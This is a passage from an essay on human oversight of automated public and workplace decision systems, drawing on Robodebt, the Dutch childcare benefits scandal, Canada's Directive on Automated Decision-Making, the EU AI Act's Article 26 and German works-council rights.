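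Green doesn't recommend removing human reviewers, and Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the danger of doing so. The scheme spread people's annual income from tax records evenly across fortnights, compared the result with what they had reported, and demanded money back when the figures didn't match. This method gives the wrong fortnightly figures for anyone whose income varies. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, and a caseworker who looked at the payslips could have seen the mistake. The government eventually conceded that debts based only on averaging were unlawful.

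Human review has other benefits that accuracy figures don't measure. An applicant can tell an officer something that is not in the data, and an officer may notice that everyone from one district ranks low and report it. But officers need information to do this. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials reviewed applications that software had marked as high-risk, but they were not told why. This made it hard for them to correct the software, and they may have searched the files for something to justify the high-risk label.

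### What would make oversight effective?

Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs enough power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. Exhaustion could undermine her self-control, and a bonus for clearing the queue could undermine her intentions. Article 26 covers power and competence fairly directly, but it does much less for an officer who is penalized for missing her targets when she takes time to check.

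An organisation can estimate how long proper checks take and staff the work accordingly. It can also test whether its overseers catch errors. Airport security does this routinely by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags and recording whether the screener notices. A benefits office could add old cases that contain known mistakes to an officer's workload, as long as nobody's payment depended on those cases.

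Such tests need to be fairly large. If the officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The office also has to count how often she overrides correct results. It should test the working conditions as well as the officer. If several trained officers all miss the same errors when given two minutes per file, the time limit is probably to blame.

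Canada links human involvement more explicitly to what is at stake. Under the federal government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, departments complete an impact assessment that places each system at one of four levels. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. Departments do the assessments themselves and need no public approval, but they must publish them, which allows outsiders to challenge them.

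The grading keeps trivial decisions from taking up scarce attention. At the top levels, however, an officer can formally make the final decision by signing the ranking, even if she lacks the time or information to assess it. The directive would need to secure both for her, as well as require her signature.

### Asking workers before the system arrives

The organisation has usually bought the system by the time an overseer discovers that she can't do her job. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work, but this doesn't give them a say. The duty doesn't apply directly to a cobot whose AI is high-risk only because it is a safety component of a machine.

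The EU's 1989 Framework Directive on workplace safety goes further. When employers plan to introduce new technology, they must consult workers or their representatives about its consequences for workers' health and safety. This applies to cobots with or without AI. Employers must listen to workers' views but can still go ahead if workers object.

In Germany, elected works councils have a stronger right. An employer needs their agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation board, to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The courts have read this broadly, so it could well cover a camera that tracks where a worker stands. A council could accept the camera on condition that nobody uses its recordings to judge the worker's speed. She could then lean in and slow the robot arm without worrying about her record. Since 2021, German law has also treated an outside expert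 as necessary when a works council has to assess AI, and the employer normally pays.

Employers need to consult the worker and the officer while the layout, the staffing and the contract can still change, so that the design can reflect what the worker knows about jammed parts and what the officer knows about how long a file takes. Even then, a works council represents the officer, not the 200 applicants. The applicants would need something like Green's public review to have any say in whether software ranks them.
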